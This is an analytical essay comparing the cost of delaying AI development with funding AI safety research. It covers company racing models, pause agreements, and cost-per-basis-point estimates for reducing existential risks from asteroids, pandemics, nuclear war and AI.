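These comparisons give each rule's effect on risk but not what customers give up for it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, another of Gan's papers, includes this loss and assumes that customers can give up at most 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during the period. Giving up that much for safety research, mostly early on, lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent without any delay. The best rule tested that also slows capability research lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

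Delay adds so little because customers lose a lot from it. When the period ends, the half of the computing power used for capability research becomes available to customers, and each month of delay postpones that. If the hardware were poorly suited to serving customers, they would lose much less from delay, and slowing capability research would improve safety with less sacrifice than safety research would.

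The answer also changes if capability research takes more than about 64 percent of computing power, because the company can then cut it with less delay. According to its 2026 accounts, one leading company spent at least 73 percent of its computing budget on uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, cutting capability research causes less delay than the alternative, so the case for leaving it alone is weaker than the main result suggests.

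These are all costs to society, and the simulation doesn't include grants, campaigns or donors. A philanthropist is unlikely to buy a fifth of a leading company's computing power, so a donor who wanted a safety floor would have to campaign for a rule, just as one who wanted delay would. The choice would then depend partly on which rule was easier to pass. Customers would oppose a safety floor if they noticed worse service, and companies would oppose delay for fear of losing their lead.

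### A year of learning before development resumes

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also examines a policy it calls "learn-then-replay". The company first spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows the original full-speed path a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, capability research at the old pace takes an eighth of it rather than half. In the strictest version, safety research gets the other seven eighths, and customers get nothing for 30 months.

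This policy leaves an 8 percent risk even if safety productivity is only 69 percent of what Gan assumes, and a 2 percent risk if Gan's assumption holds. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

The 13 percent figure is low partly because it is measured over five years. Services improve so quickly at full speed that about 93 percent of their five-year value comes after the second year. Measured over two years, customers lose all of the services' value. If the full-speed period lasted 36 months rather than 18, the five-year loss would be 43 percent.

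A gentler version loses much less value. The company learns for 7.5 months, then gives 21 percent of its computing power to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. This reduces five-year value by 4.1 percent and leaves an 8 percent risk, but only if safety research is as productive as assumed.

If safety research is too unproductive, a company may be unable to keep a promise of both a strict limit on danger and a short delay. In the simulation, without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the monthly cap. Getting below the cap takes nearly six halvings of the hazard. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if the company does nothing else, so the work takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If safety productivity is less than 57 percent of the assumed level, no policy can keep both promises. Learn-then-replay keeps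 them at 69 percent or above, and the paper doesn't establish whether any policy can do so between those levels.

### If the starting risk is lower

Because many people consider a 75 percent risk far too high, Gan reran the simulation with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, assuming that a pause still removes the same fraction of the hazard. The required productivity levels stay at 57 and 69 percent because the monthly cap falls in proportion to the risk. The caps in the table below come from these reruns, and the last two columns scale down the earlier results in the same way.

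| Risk at full speed | Monthly cap for all companies together | Risk removed by a month's pause at the start | Risk left by learn-then-replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.9% | 293 basis points | 8% |
| 25% | 1.0% | 182 basis points | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.37% | 80 basis points | 0.6% |
| 5% | 0.18% | 41 basis points | 0.3% |

The benefit of a pause falls more slowly than the starting risk. When the starting risk drops by two thirds, from 75 to 25 percent, the value of the first month of a pause drops by only 38 percent. This is because removing part of the danger achieves less when the remaining danger is high.

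Whether the strictest policy is worth the delay depends on the starting risk. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy nearly all of the five-year value of services. At a 75 percent risk, full speed delivers about 25 percent of that value on average and learn-then-replay about 80 percent, so customers gain from the delay even on this narrow measure. At 10 percent, full speed delivers 90 percent and learn-then-replay about 86. The case for the policy then depends on what would be lost after those five years, including everyone's life. The gentler version roughly breaks even on services alone at a starting risk of 5 percent.

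### What rivals do to these results

The simulation assumes that companies obey the rules and that computing power keeps growing whatever the government does. It represents foreign competition only by capping the delay at one year. Researchers use racing models to study how competing companies would choose their own speed.

In the companion paper by Gan, three companies compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early improves the chance of winning it. A catastrophe caused by any one of them would ruin all three. If they decided together, they would accept a month of delay whenever it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A company deciding alone requires a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much, because it counts only a third of the hazard its own speed creates and delay lowers its chance of winning the prize.

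In the model, racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75 percent risk. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 percent. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent. Neither case includes a foreign rival that would limit the delay, so 69 months is hard to take seriously as a forecast. Gan also sets the strength of competition to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so the model offers an explanation for a race but isn't evidence that one is under way.

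The model is still useful to donors. In it, persuading one company to slow down reduces risk much less than a common rule that all three companies follow. If one company adopted the slow pace, its rivals would cut capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk would fall from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve.

Competition also reduces the benefit of safety research. When models become safer, racing is less risky for each company, so they all go faster. A 25 percent rise in safety productivity would lower the risk from 75 to 63 percent at the original speed, but because the companies speed up, the risk falls only to 66 percent. In the cases that Gan tests, this response cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. Companies also speed up under a safety floor, which leaves the risk at 54 percent rather than 46. A binding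 limit on capability research would prevent this response, which is a reason to combine it with safety research.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about competition with a different model, in which companies divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. With more companies in the race, more of the pool goes to speed and the conditional risk of doom rises. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects to lose on average from AGI. Dziuda, a co-author, explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

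The two models differ on whether competitors slow down when one company does. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company credibly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, this depends on the size of the prize. With three companies, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would have without it. If it is worth less, they speed up. A donor who pays for a campaign to slow one company is therefore betting that its competitors think the prize is large enough for them to slow down too.

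Limiting computing power can also make the outcome worse, because companies in a race with few competitors may spend additional resources on safety as well as speed, according to UChicago Harris. In this model, more resources always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk depends on the number of companies. Campaigns to restrict chips aim to delay AI, but they might also reduce safety research.

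In Gan's model, companies would have no incentive to race if they all published their capability findings immediately. None could get ahead, so all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign competitors could read whatever they published.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a further problem for an agreement between countries, which is that each side could secretly resume development during a pause. The leader is safer than the size of its lead suggests, because a follower that has been copying it learns less as the gap closes. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier and the less time the other side has to notice and respond. In one example, the two countries can sustain the agreement for 18.9 months.

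## Cost estimates for targeted risk reduction

None of these models gives the price of an actual project. Other researchers have added up the cost of a particular measure and estimated what fraction of a risk it would remove. Multiplying that fraction by the size of the risk gives the number of basis points removed.

Estimates of the cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) range from about $50,000 to more than $1,000 trillion. Some of this variation reflects real differences between risks, since some are much smaller than one basis point and so can't be reduced by that much. Much of the rest arises because researchers have mostly had to guess what fraction of a risk the spending would remove.

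### Asteroids

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, made an early estimate for a program to find and deflect asteroids large enough to end humanity. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports the result as about $2.50 per life-year saved. The figure is so low because it counts everyone who would live if the population stayed at 10 billion for 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* survived. One basis point (0.01%) of that future is 1.6 trillion life-years, so $2.50 per life-year equals $4 trillion per basis point.

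Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, redid the calculation for surveys astronomers have already carried out, which cost about $600 million. These surveys have tracked more than 95 percent of nearby asteroids at least 1 kilometer across, and very probably all those of 10 kilometers or more. The chance of an asteroid of the larger size hitting Earth is about 1 in 1.5 million per century. Newberry assumes that such an impact would have a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, and that early warning would give a 5 percent chance of preventing the damage.

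On these assumptions, the surveys removed an extinction risk of

1/1,500,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 1 in 3 billion

This is about three millionths of a basis point, at a cost of $180 trillion per basis point. Newberry expresses the result as $18,000 per life saved if humanity stays on Earth, or 500 million lives saved per dollar if it spreads through the solar system. The cost per basis point is the same in both cases, so it is the better unit for comparing projects.

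Newberry also estimates that finding the remaining large asteroids would cost $1,800 per life saved. This implies that the last part of a nearly finished search is ten times better value than the rest, which would be strange. Newberry puts the remaining risk at 1 in 150 million and assumes that $1.2 billion would remove all of it. The forum post *How much funding would it take to fully fund all extinction risk* quotes a different version of the estimate, in which the same $1.2 billion reduces the risk by only 1 in 300 billion. The second figure is 2,000 times smaller, which matches multiplying the first by Newberry's own 1 percent and 1 in 20. It implies a cost of $36,000 trillion per basis point.

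Searching for asteroids is still worthwhile as ordinary public safety, since most of the remaining danger comes from small asteroids that could destroy a city but not humanity. According to the Darden School of Business, Asa Palley and colleagues used a decision tree to evaluate two telescopes. The first, a $700 million observatory in Chile, is worth its cost if a life is valued at more than $1.18 million. Adding an $800 million space telescope is worthwhile if a life is valued at more than $3 million. An American road safety agency uses a value of $14.2 million.

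### Biosecurity

Using World Bank figures, Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate that ensuring every country's health system meets minimum international standards for a century would cost about $250 billion. The World Bank expected such systems to prevent at least 20 percent of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume they would reduce extinction risk by only 1 percent, because anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical care.

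They estimate the risk itself in three ways. In an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference, the median participant gave a 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and 0.05 percent for a natural one. The calculation with the higher figure is short:

- A 2 percent risk is 200 basis points.
- Removing 1 percent of it removes 2 basis points.
- $250 billion ÷ 2 = $125 billion per basis point.

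With the lower figure, the price is $5 trillion.

The second method starts from an official study of accidents in American laboratories that modify dangerous viruses. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double the accident risk to include deliberate misuse and multiply by four to include other countries, which gives a 0.016 to 0.8 percent chance of a pandemic each year. They then assume one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". On these assumptions, reducing extinction risk by one basis point would cost between $31 trillion and $1,600 trillion.

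The third method extrapolates from past attacks and wars. In the data on chemical and biological terrorism, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. If that pattern held for even the largest attacks, about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. If there were one attack a year and a tenth of these extreme attacks caused extinction, the risk would be 0.014 percent per century and the cost would be $18 trillion. The same method applied to wars gives $50 trillion.

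The cost estimates differ by a factor of more than 10,000, although the project and the fraction of risk removed are the same in each. The historical methods leave out the main concern, that biotechnology may soon put biological weapons within reach of many more people. The survey includes that concern but is only a collection of opinions.

All these prices are also too high in one respect, because they include the whole $250 billion even though better health systems would save many lives in ordinary outbreaks as well as reduce extinction risk. Cheaper options may exist too. In 2017 the office supporting the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while its counterpart for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million.

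### Food without sunlight

A large nuclear war could fill the upper atmosphere with smoke and block much of the sun's light for years, but the world stores only about half a year of food. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) examines preparations to produce food that needs little sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Funding would go to planning, research and pilot plants.

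They run two versions of the model, one using a survey of researchers and the other using Sandberg's own estimates. These are the average inputs for nuclear war:

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |
| Chance of full-scale nuclear war per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Years for which the preparations stay useful | 20 | 75 |
| Share of humanity's long-term prospects lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
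| Share of that loss prevented | 30% | 20% |

Multiplying the survey inputs (0.6 percent × 20 × 42 percent × 30 percent) gives about 150 basis points for $80 million, or roughly $500,000 per basis point. Sandberg's inputs give about $800,000 per basis point.

These prices are hard to believe. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at one in 1,000 per century, or 2 basis points over 20 years, while the survey version implies about 500. Using Ord's figure raises the price to about $130 million per basis point in the survey version and $27 million in Sandberg's. Part of the gap between the risk estimates may arise because the survey also counts lasting damage too small for Ord to call an existential catastrophe.

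The survey is weak evidence. Eight of the 32 researchers who received it replied, and four of those eight were affiliated with ALLFED, the organization that promotes these foods and ran the survey. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge the likely bias. They also acknowledge that a backup food supply might make governments less afraid of nuclear war, but they expect this to cancel only a few percent of the benefit.

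### One more AI safety researcher

The same paper compares these foods with AI safety research, and its estimate for the research is simple enough to rework from the average inputs:

1. The existential risk from AI is about 5.4 percent, or 540 basis points.
2. Doubling all the safety work that people would otherwise do would avert 3 percent of the bad outcomes, or about 16 basis points.
3. The field will have about 500 researchers when dangerous systems arrive, so each of the 500 extra researchers removes 0.032 basis points on average.
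4. Returns diminish, so the first extra researcher removes 1.4 times the average, or 0.045.
5. Each person who joins now leads others to join, for a total of 2.3 researchers and 0.104 basis points.
6. A career costs $6 million, which gives about $58 million per basis point.

The paper's full range, which allows for uncertainty in every input, runs from $10 million to $5 billion. Denkenberger and colleagues conclude that the foods are probably the better investment. Their confidence is 84 percent for the hundred-millionth dollar in the survey version and 98 percent for the next dollar. These percentages depend on the nuclear risk estimates above. With Ord's figure, the foods and the research cost about the same.

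Step 5 leaves out the salaries of the other 1.3 researchers, and including them raises the cost to about $130 million. The original figure is closer to the donor's cost, and the $130 million is closer to society's. The estimate also assumes a full career, which may be too generous if advanced AI arrives within a few years. Each new researcher would also matter less in a larger field.

### A package for the American government

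Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, ask whether a large program would pass the cost-benefit tests that American agencies already use. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, whether or not humanity recovers. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a risk of 17 percent per century, or about 1.85 percent in the next decade.

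Their package would cost about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. They expect it to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, and consider 0.5 points a better estimate. At $400 billion, each basis point (0.01 percentage points) of risk reduction costs $40 billion if the reduction is 0.1 points, or $8 billion if it is 0.5.

The benefit estimate uses the value that agencies place on preventing a death. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest official figure, this is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years. The package passes a cost-benefit test even if only Americans now alive count. With a 0.5-point reduction, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are 20 times the costs.

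The cost of reducing risk varies widely within the package. About $300 billion goes to biosecurity and only about $10 billion each to AI and nuclear risk. If the package achieved its total reduction of 0.1 percentage points by removing the same fraction of each danger, about 5 percent, the AI part would cost about $2 billion per basis point, the nuclear part $4 billion and the biosecurity part $180 billion. But the biosecurity part could also be justified by its economic benefits. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the annual cost of that part.

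A donor could pay only for a campaign to get Congress to fund this package, not for the package itself, and that campaign might fail, as a campaign for delay might.

### How much is worth spending on AI risk

Jones earlier modeled when society should stop using a dangerous AI. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), he assumes that development continues and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. The comparison is only suggestive, since the pandemic was short and, as Jones says, nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount.

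A better argument uses the value American agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, that $100,000 could justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income annually, if the spending worked.

In the model, the risk that remains after spending is

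δ₀ × (1 − φ + φe^(−αx))

Here δ₀ is the risk without spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, x is the share of GDP spent each year, and α measures how well the spending works. In the main case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, spending can remove up to half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, or 8.3 percent if the risk is only 0.5 percent.

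Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly those in which the risk was low and spending achieved little. These figures exclude future generations. Giving them as much total weight as the present population, with each life worth twice as much, raises the average to 18.4 percent.

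These results measure willingness to pay. They are not evidence that safety spending works, because Jones assumes its effect. In the main case, which is very pessimistic, spending a year of American output (about $28 trillion) removes 25 basis points of risk, or $1.1 trillion per basis point. If spending were as effective as in the estimate for AI safety researchers, a small sum would remove nearly all the removable risk, and Jones's formula would put optimal spending at only about 0.01 percent of GDP, or $3 billion a year. A large optimal budget can therefore mean that safety is expensive, and it is weak evidence of what the next dollar would achieve.

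### What a basis point is worth to different funders

For donors who care about the long-term future, the 0.01% Fund's $100 million to $1 billion per basis point is a rough benchmark.

Gregory Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* gives figures for donors who count only people now alive. Lewis starts with 7.6 billion people who have an average of 32.5 years left, or 247 billion life-years, and a 1 percent extinction risk spread evenly over the century. Removing one basis point of immediate risk would save 24.7 million life-years. Removing one basis point spread over the century would save about a fifth as many, because many of those people will die of other causes first.

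Newberry puts the cost of saving a life through the best conventional charities at about $3,500, or $70 per life-year if each person saved lives another 50 years. At that rate, a basis point of risk reduction is worth about $1.7 billion if the danger is immediate and $370 million if it is spread over the century. So a donor who gives no weight to future people could still accept many of the prices in the 0.01% Fund's range.

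Governments should be willing to pay far more, because they already spend millions of dollars to prevent a single death. Under Shulman and Thornley's most cautious assumptions, reducing existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) is worth $65 billion to the United States. At Jones's $10 million per life, without discounting, it is worth about $330 billion.

| Measure | Cost per basis point | Assumption that matters most |
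|---|---|---|
| Food without sunlight, original inputs | $50,000 to $50 million | How much of humanity's future a nuclear war would destroy |
| Food without sunlight, Ord's nuclear risk | $27 million to $130 million | Preparation prevents 20 to 30% of the loss |
| AI safety researchers | $10 million to $5 billion | Doubling the work averts 3% of bad outcomes |
| American package (catastrophes killing 5 billion) | $8 billion to $40 billion | It lowers the decade's risk by 0.1 to 0.5 points |
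| Health systems, risk from survey | $125 billion to $5 trillion | They remove 1% of extinction risk |
| Health systems, risk from past data | $18 trillion to $1,600 trillion | Past data are a guide to future weapons |
| Asteroid defense, 2007 estimate | $4 trillion | It works half the time |
| Asteroid surveys so far | $180 trillion | Warning prevents 1 impact in 20 |

By these figures, private donors can afford to prepare food supplies and fund AI safety research. The American package is a good use of public money but too expensive for philanthropy. The figures don't justify asteroid work or general improvements to health systems, but other reasons do.

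### How firm the numbers are

Estimates are most reliable for asteroids. The record of past impacts shows how often objects of each size hit Earth, astronomers can count how many they have found, and the costs come from real budgets. According to Open Philanthropy, successive official reports lowered the estimated average number of deaths from asteroids from 150 a year to 91. Estimates for ordinary pandemics are the next most reliable, because several have happened. There has never been a full-scale nuclear war, but researchers can study false alarms and near misses. For engineered pandemics and advanced AI, which make up most of the total risk in Ord's estimates, researchers rely mainly on judgment.

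Even for asteroids, the fraction of risk removed is a guess. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* follows Matheny in assuming that defenses would be 50 percent effective, while Newberry uses 5 percent as a placeholder. In biosecurity, replacing the assumed 1 percent with the World Bank's 20 percent would cut the lowest cost estimate from $125 billion to about $6 billion. For AI safety research, the plausible effect of doubling the work ranges from 0.1 to 10 percent, which alone moves the estimate from $1.7 billion to $17 million. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure by asking readers to imagine 1,000 worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one.

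Because these estimates are so uncertain, a donor who picks the project with the lowest estimated cost will tend to pick one whose estimate is too low. The lowest figures in the table therefore deserve the most suspicion.

It may be easier to judge how much risk a project would have to remove to justify its cost. Ord has suggested a budget of $80 million a year for the body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention, or $800 million over a decade. At a standard of $1 billion per basis point, that spending would have to remove 0.8 basis points, which is less than 3 percent of the decade's risk from engineered pandemics on Ord's figures. The $10 billion for AI in Shulman and Thornley's package would have to remove nearly 10 percent of the decade's AI risk to meet the same standard, but only about 0.15 percent at the $65 billion that a basis point is worth to the American government.

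## Calculations that set delay against research funding

The cost estimates above cover only targeted work. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner made an early attempt to price halting a technology, asking whether a particle collider was worth the tiny chance that it would destroy the Earth. More recent calculations compare delaying AI with spending more on safety research. They often mix the donor's spending with the losses to society.

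### Stopping a collider

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory began smashing gold nuclei together in 2000, some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical speck of matter containing strange quarks. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it would absorb nearby nuclei and could keep growing until the Earth was a dense ball about 100 meters across. Most physicists considered each of these steps highly unlikely.

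Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a critical review of the book, goes through Posner's figures:

- The collider brings benefits of $250 million a year. Over ten years, discounted at 3 percent, they come to about $2.1 billion.
- It costs $1.7 billion, which leaves a net benefit of about $400 million.
- Destroying the Earth would cost $600 trillion. This counts 6 billion deaths, doubled to allow for future people, at $50,000 each.
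- At a chance of 1 in 10 million a year, the expected loss over ten years is about $500 million.

The collider is therefore a net loss of $100 million to society. Ten years of operation carry a risk of one in a million, or 0.01 basis points. Canceling the project would remove that risk at a cost of $400 million, or $40 billion per basis point. That is less than the $65 billion that reducing risk by one basis point is worth to the American government on Shulman and Thornley's most cautious assumptions.

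But small changes to Posner's assumptions reverse the answer. He chose a probability between the upper bounds that two teams of physicists had calculated, one at Brookhaven and one at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He also cut the usual value of a life by a factor of about 100 for very small risks, and Parson finds none of his reasons persuasive. The next table shows the expected loss under other choices. The collider is worth building only if the expected loss is below $400 million.

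| Chance of disaster per year | Expected loss, Posner's value of a life | Expected loss, value 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500,000 (Brookhaven team, revised) | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
| 1 in 10 million (Posner) | $500 million | $50 billion |
| 1 in 500 million (CERN team) | $10 million | $1 billion |
| 1 in 500 billion (Brookhaven team, lowest) | $10,000 | $1 million |

The benefits are just as uncertain. If they were $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the collider would barely cover its costs even if it were perfectly safe. The timing of the decision also matters, because stopping can't recover money already spent on construction, which finished in 1999. If more than $100 million of the $1.7 billion had been spent by then, switching the machine on would be worthwhile by Posner's figures.

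Physicists objected to these calculations. Gary Feldman of Harvard told The Harvard Crimson that the risk was so close to zero that weighing it against benefits was unhelpful. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, points out that such probabilities are upper limits on the chance that the laws of nature permit the disaster at all, unlike the odds in a lottery, which somebody eventually wins. If the laws don't permit it, the collider can run forever without danger, so adding up a yearly risk over ten years is misleading.

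Even a low upper limit on the probability of a global catastrophe may be too high. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) argues that such a limit should be judged by the expected loss it allows. With six billion people alive, a published limit of 1 in 50 million allows for up to 120 expected deaths.

Posner wanted Congress to consider a federal board that would review research in fields such as high-energy physics and nanotechnology, and forbid projects that put human survival at undue risk. Parson doubts that Posner's arithmetic would help such a board much. Since the only obvious way to limit the strangelet risk is to close or restrict the research, the decision would probably depend on how people weigh caution against the pursuit of knowledge.

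Posner also worked backwards from spending to probability, dividing what society spends on avoiding a disaster by what the disaster would cost. Spending $1 million a year makes sense at a probability of about 1 in 600 million, and a higher probability would suggest spending more. Parson objected that the ratio doesn't show what more spending would achieve, which is also true for AI. If no available measure can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it is zero, however terrible the outcome.

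### Twice the time or eight times the money

AI differs from the collider because donors can pay for research that may make the technology safer. *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, compares funding this research with buying time. The post responds to a critic of an open letter that asked for more alignment funding. The critic thought campaigners should concentrate on stopping dangerous AI instead.

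The post assumes that

alignment progress = productivity × T × √N

where T is the time available and N is the number of trained researchers. Twice the time gives twice the progress, but twice the researchers give only 1.41 times as much, because some work has to happen in sequence and extra people get in each other's way. Productivity depends on how advanced the available AI systems are.

If a delay doubled the time available and the field used the extra time to double the number of researchers, progress would be 2 × √2, or about 2.83, times as great. Funding alone could match this by multiplying the number of researchers by eight, since √8 is also about 2.83. According to the post, a delay might achieve somewhat less, because regulation may slow AI more in the early years, when the systems available for study are less useful.

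The factor of eight assumes that progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, N, which the post gives only as a very rough estimate. If progress grows with N^a, matching the effect of doubling the time takes 2^(1/a) times as many researchers, and matching the effect of doubling both the time and the researchers takes 2^((1+a)/a) times as many.

| Progress grows with | Researchers needed to match twice the time | To match twice the time and twice the researchers |
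|---|---|---|
| N | 2 times | 4 times |
| N^0.75 | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| √N | 4 times | 8 times |
| N^0.25 | 16 times | 32 times |

Matching a shorter delay takes a smaller increase in researchers. If AI is five years away, a one-year delay adds 20 percent to the time available. Under the square-root rule, 44 percent more researchers for the whole five years would have the same effect.

The post treats doubled funding as roughly doubled expertise, but experts take years to train, so finding enough of them may be harder than funding them. A donor who expects dangerous AI in two years can't create eight times as many experts by then, whatever the budget. A two-year delay would at least give existing researchers two more years to work.

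### Comparing like with like

The post then supposes that doubling the time available would take a ten-year delay, which would cost AI companies $5 trillion in expected value. The equivalent increase in funding would raise alignment spending from $0.2 billion to $1.6 billion a year. The post concludes that this funding looks much easier to obtain than the delay, especially compared with the American military budget of $800 billion.

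The $5,000 billion is a social cost, or at least the part that falls on companies, while the $1.6 billion is what a funder would pay. The first is also a total for ten years and the second an annual rate. Spending an extra $1.4 billion a year for ten years costs $14 billion, so on social cost the delay is about 360 times as expensive, not the more than 3,000 times found by dividing the original figures. This still strongly favors research, if more funding can substitute for more time.

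A donor who campaigns for delay doesn't pay the $5,000 billion, and a donor who pays for an open letter asking the government to fund alignment doesn't pay the $14 billion. One reply to the post says that funding and regulation draw on different resources, and that the choice may be where to put advocacy. In that case the donor should compare the two campaigns' chances of success per dollar. The $5,000 billion still matters, because companies that stand to lose it will fight the regulation and make the campaign for delay less likely to succeed.

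The post's figures are also out of date. It put spending by four large technology companies on infrastructure, mostly for AI, at $235 billion a year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to make $720 billion to $740 billion of capital investments that year. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives Amazon's own forecast as about $220 billion and Microsoft's as about $170 billion. A July estimate by the data company FactSet, quoted in *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (EconoTimes, 2026), was higher, at nearly $800 billion, because it included finance leases and customers' prepayments.

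Not all of this money goes to AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter. Still, investment has roughly tripled in two years, and Fitzgerald expects it to reach a trillion dollars in 2027 unless somebody slows the industry substantially.

AI safety spending isn't reported in quarterly accounts, so any total for 2026 is a guess. The post's range for 2024 was $0.1 billion to $0.2 billion. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) assumed that funders had set aside $4 billion for AI risk and were spending at most 3 percent of it, or $120 million, a year. If safety spending has grown as fast as the four companies' investments, it is now about $0.6 billion. If it has not grown, the companies are investing more than 3,000 times as much. Counting the companies' own safety work could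 make the total many times larger, since even 1 percent of their capital spending would be over $7 billion.

If the value lost through delay has also tripled, a ten-year delay would cost $15,500 billion, or about $1.55 trillion a year. An eightfold rise in safety funding would cost an extra $14 billion over the decade if current spending is $0.2 billion a year, and $43 billion if it is $0.6 billion. Research would therefore still be hundreds of times cheaper for society than delay. This is a crude update, because investment is not the same as lost value. A delay would save some of the investment, but customers would lose benefits that never appear in company accounts.

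The square-root rule also allows a proper comparison for a donor. If a donor has $10 million, AI is five years away and the field spends $0.2 billion a year, spreading the donation over those five years raises the field's budget by 1 percent and its progress by 0.5 percent. A one-year delay would raise progress by 20 percent, or 40 times as much, so a $10 million campaign for that delay is the better choice if its chance of success is above 1 in 40. The donation makes less difference to a larger field, so the threshold falls to 1 in 120 if the field already spends $0.6 billion a year and to 1 in 1,400 if it spends $7 billion.

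The size of the safety budget, which nobody knows well, matters more to the donor than the trillions do. Research grants look better when the field is small because each dollar adds proportionally more to it.

### What a day of delay is worth

Delay also changes how long people live, whether or not anyone does research in the meantime. One rough estimate values a single day's delay to AGI at about $500 million. It starts with the charity evaluator GiveWell, which reckons that an extra $300 million would save about 30,000 lives, or roughly $0.50 for each additional day that someone lives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, delaying it by a day gives each person a tenth of a day on average:

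10 percent × 10 billion people × $0.50 = $500 million

With the actual population of about 8 billion, the figure is $400 million. On this reasoning, a year's delay is worth about $150 billion to someone who would otherwise donate to GiveWell's charities, and a $10 million campaign for that delay would break even with about a 1 in 15,000 chance of success.

The estimate assumes that the delay leaves the risk at 10 percent and only postpones the disaster. It also omits the other 90 percent of cases, in which AGI turns out well but arrives a day late. By Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, an expected 153,000 people would lose whatever a successful AI would have given them. The next table values that loss at the same $0.50 a day.

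| Extra life AI would give each person who dies during the delay | Gain from a day's delay | Loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.4 billion | none | +$0.4 billion |
| 10 years | $0.4 billion | $0.3 billion | +$0.1 billion |
| 50 years | $0.4 billion | $1.4 billion | −$1.0 billion |
| 1,400 years | $0.4 billion | $39 billion | −$39 billion |

The balance turns negative at about 14 extra years of life per person. Many of those who die on a given day are old, so ordinary medical progress might give them less than that. A cure for aging, delivered promptly to everyone, would give them far more. If each person would gain 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's model, merely postponing a launch is worthwhile only if the launch has more than a 92 percent chance of killing everyone.

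If a delay also makes AI safer, its net effect can become positive again. If survivors live 1,400 years, removing one basis point of risk saves 800,000 of these long lives on average. Each day of delay loses 153,000 of them, so it has to remove at least 0.19 basis points of risk to break even, or about 70 basis points a year. McAleese's guess of 100 basis points a year is above this threshold.

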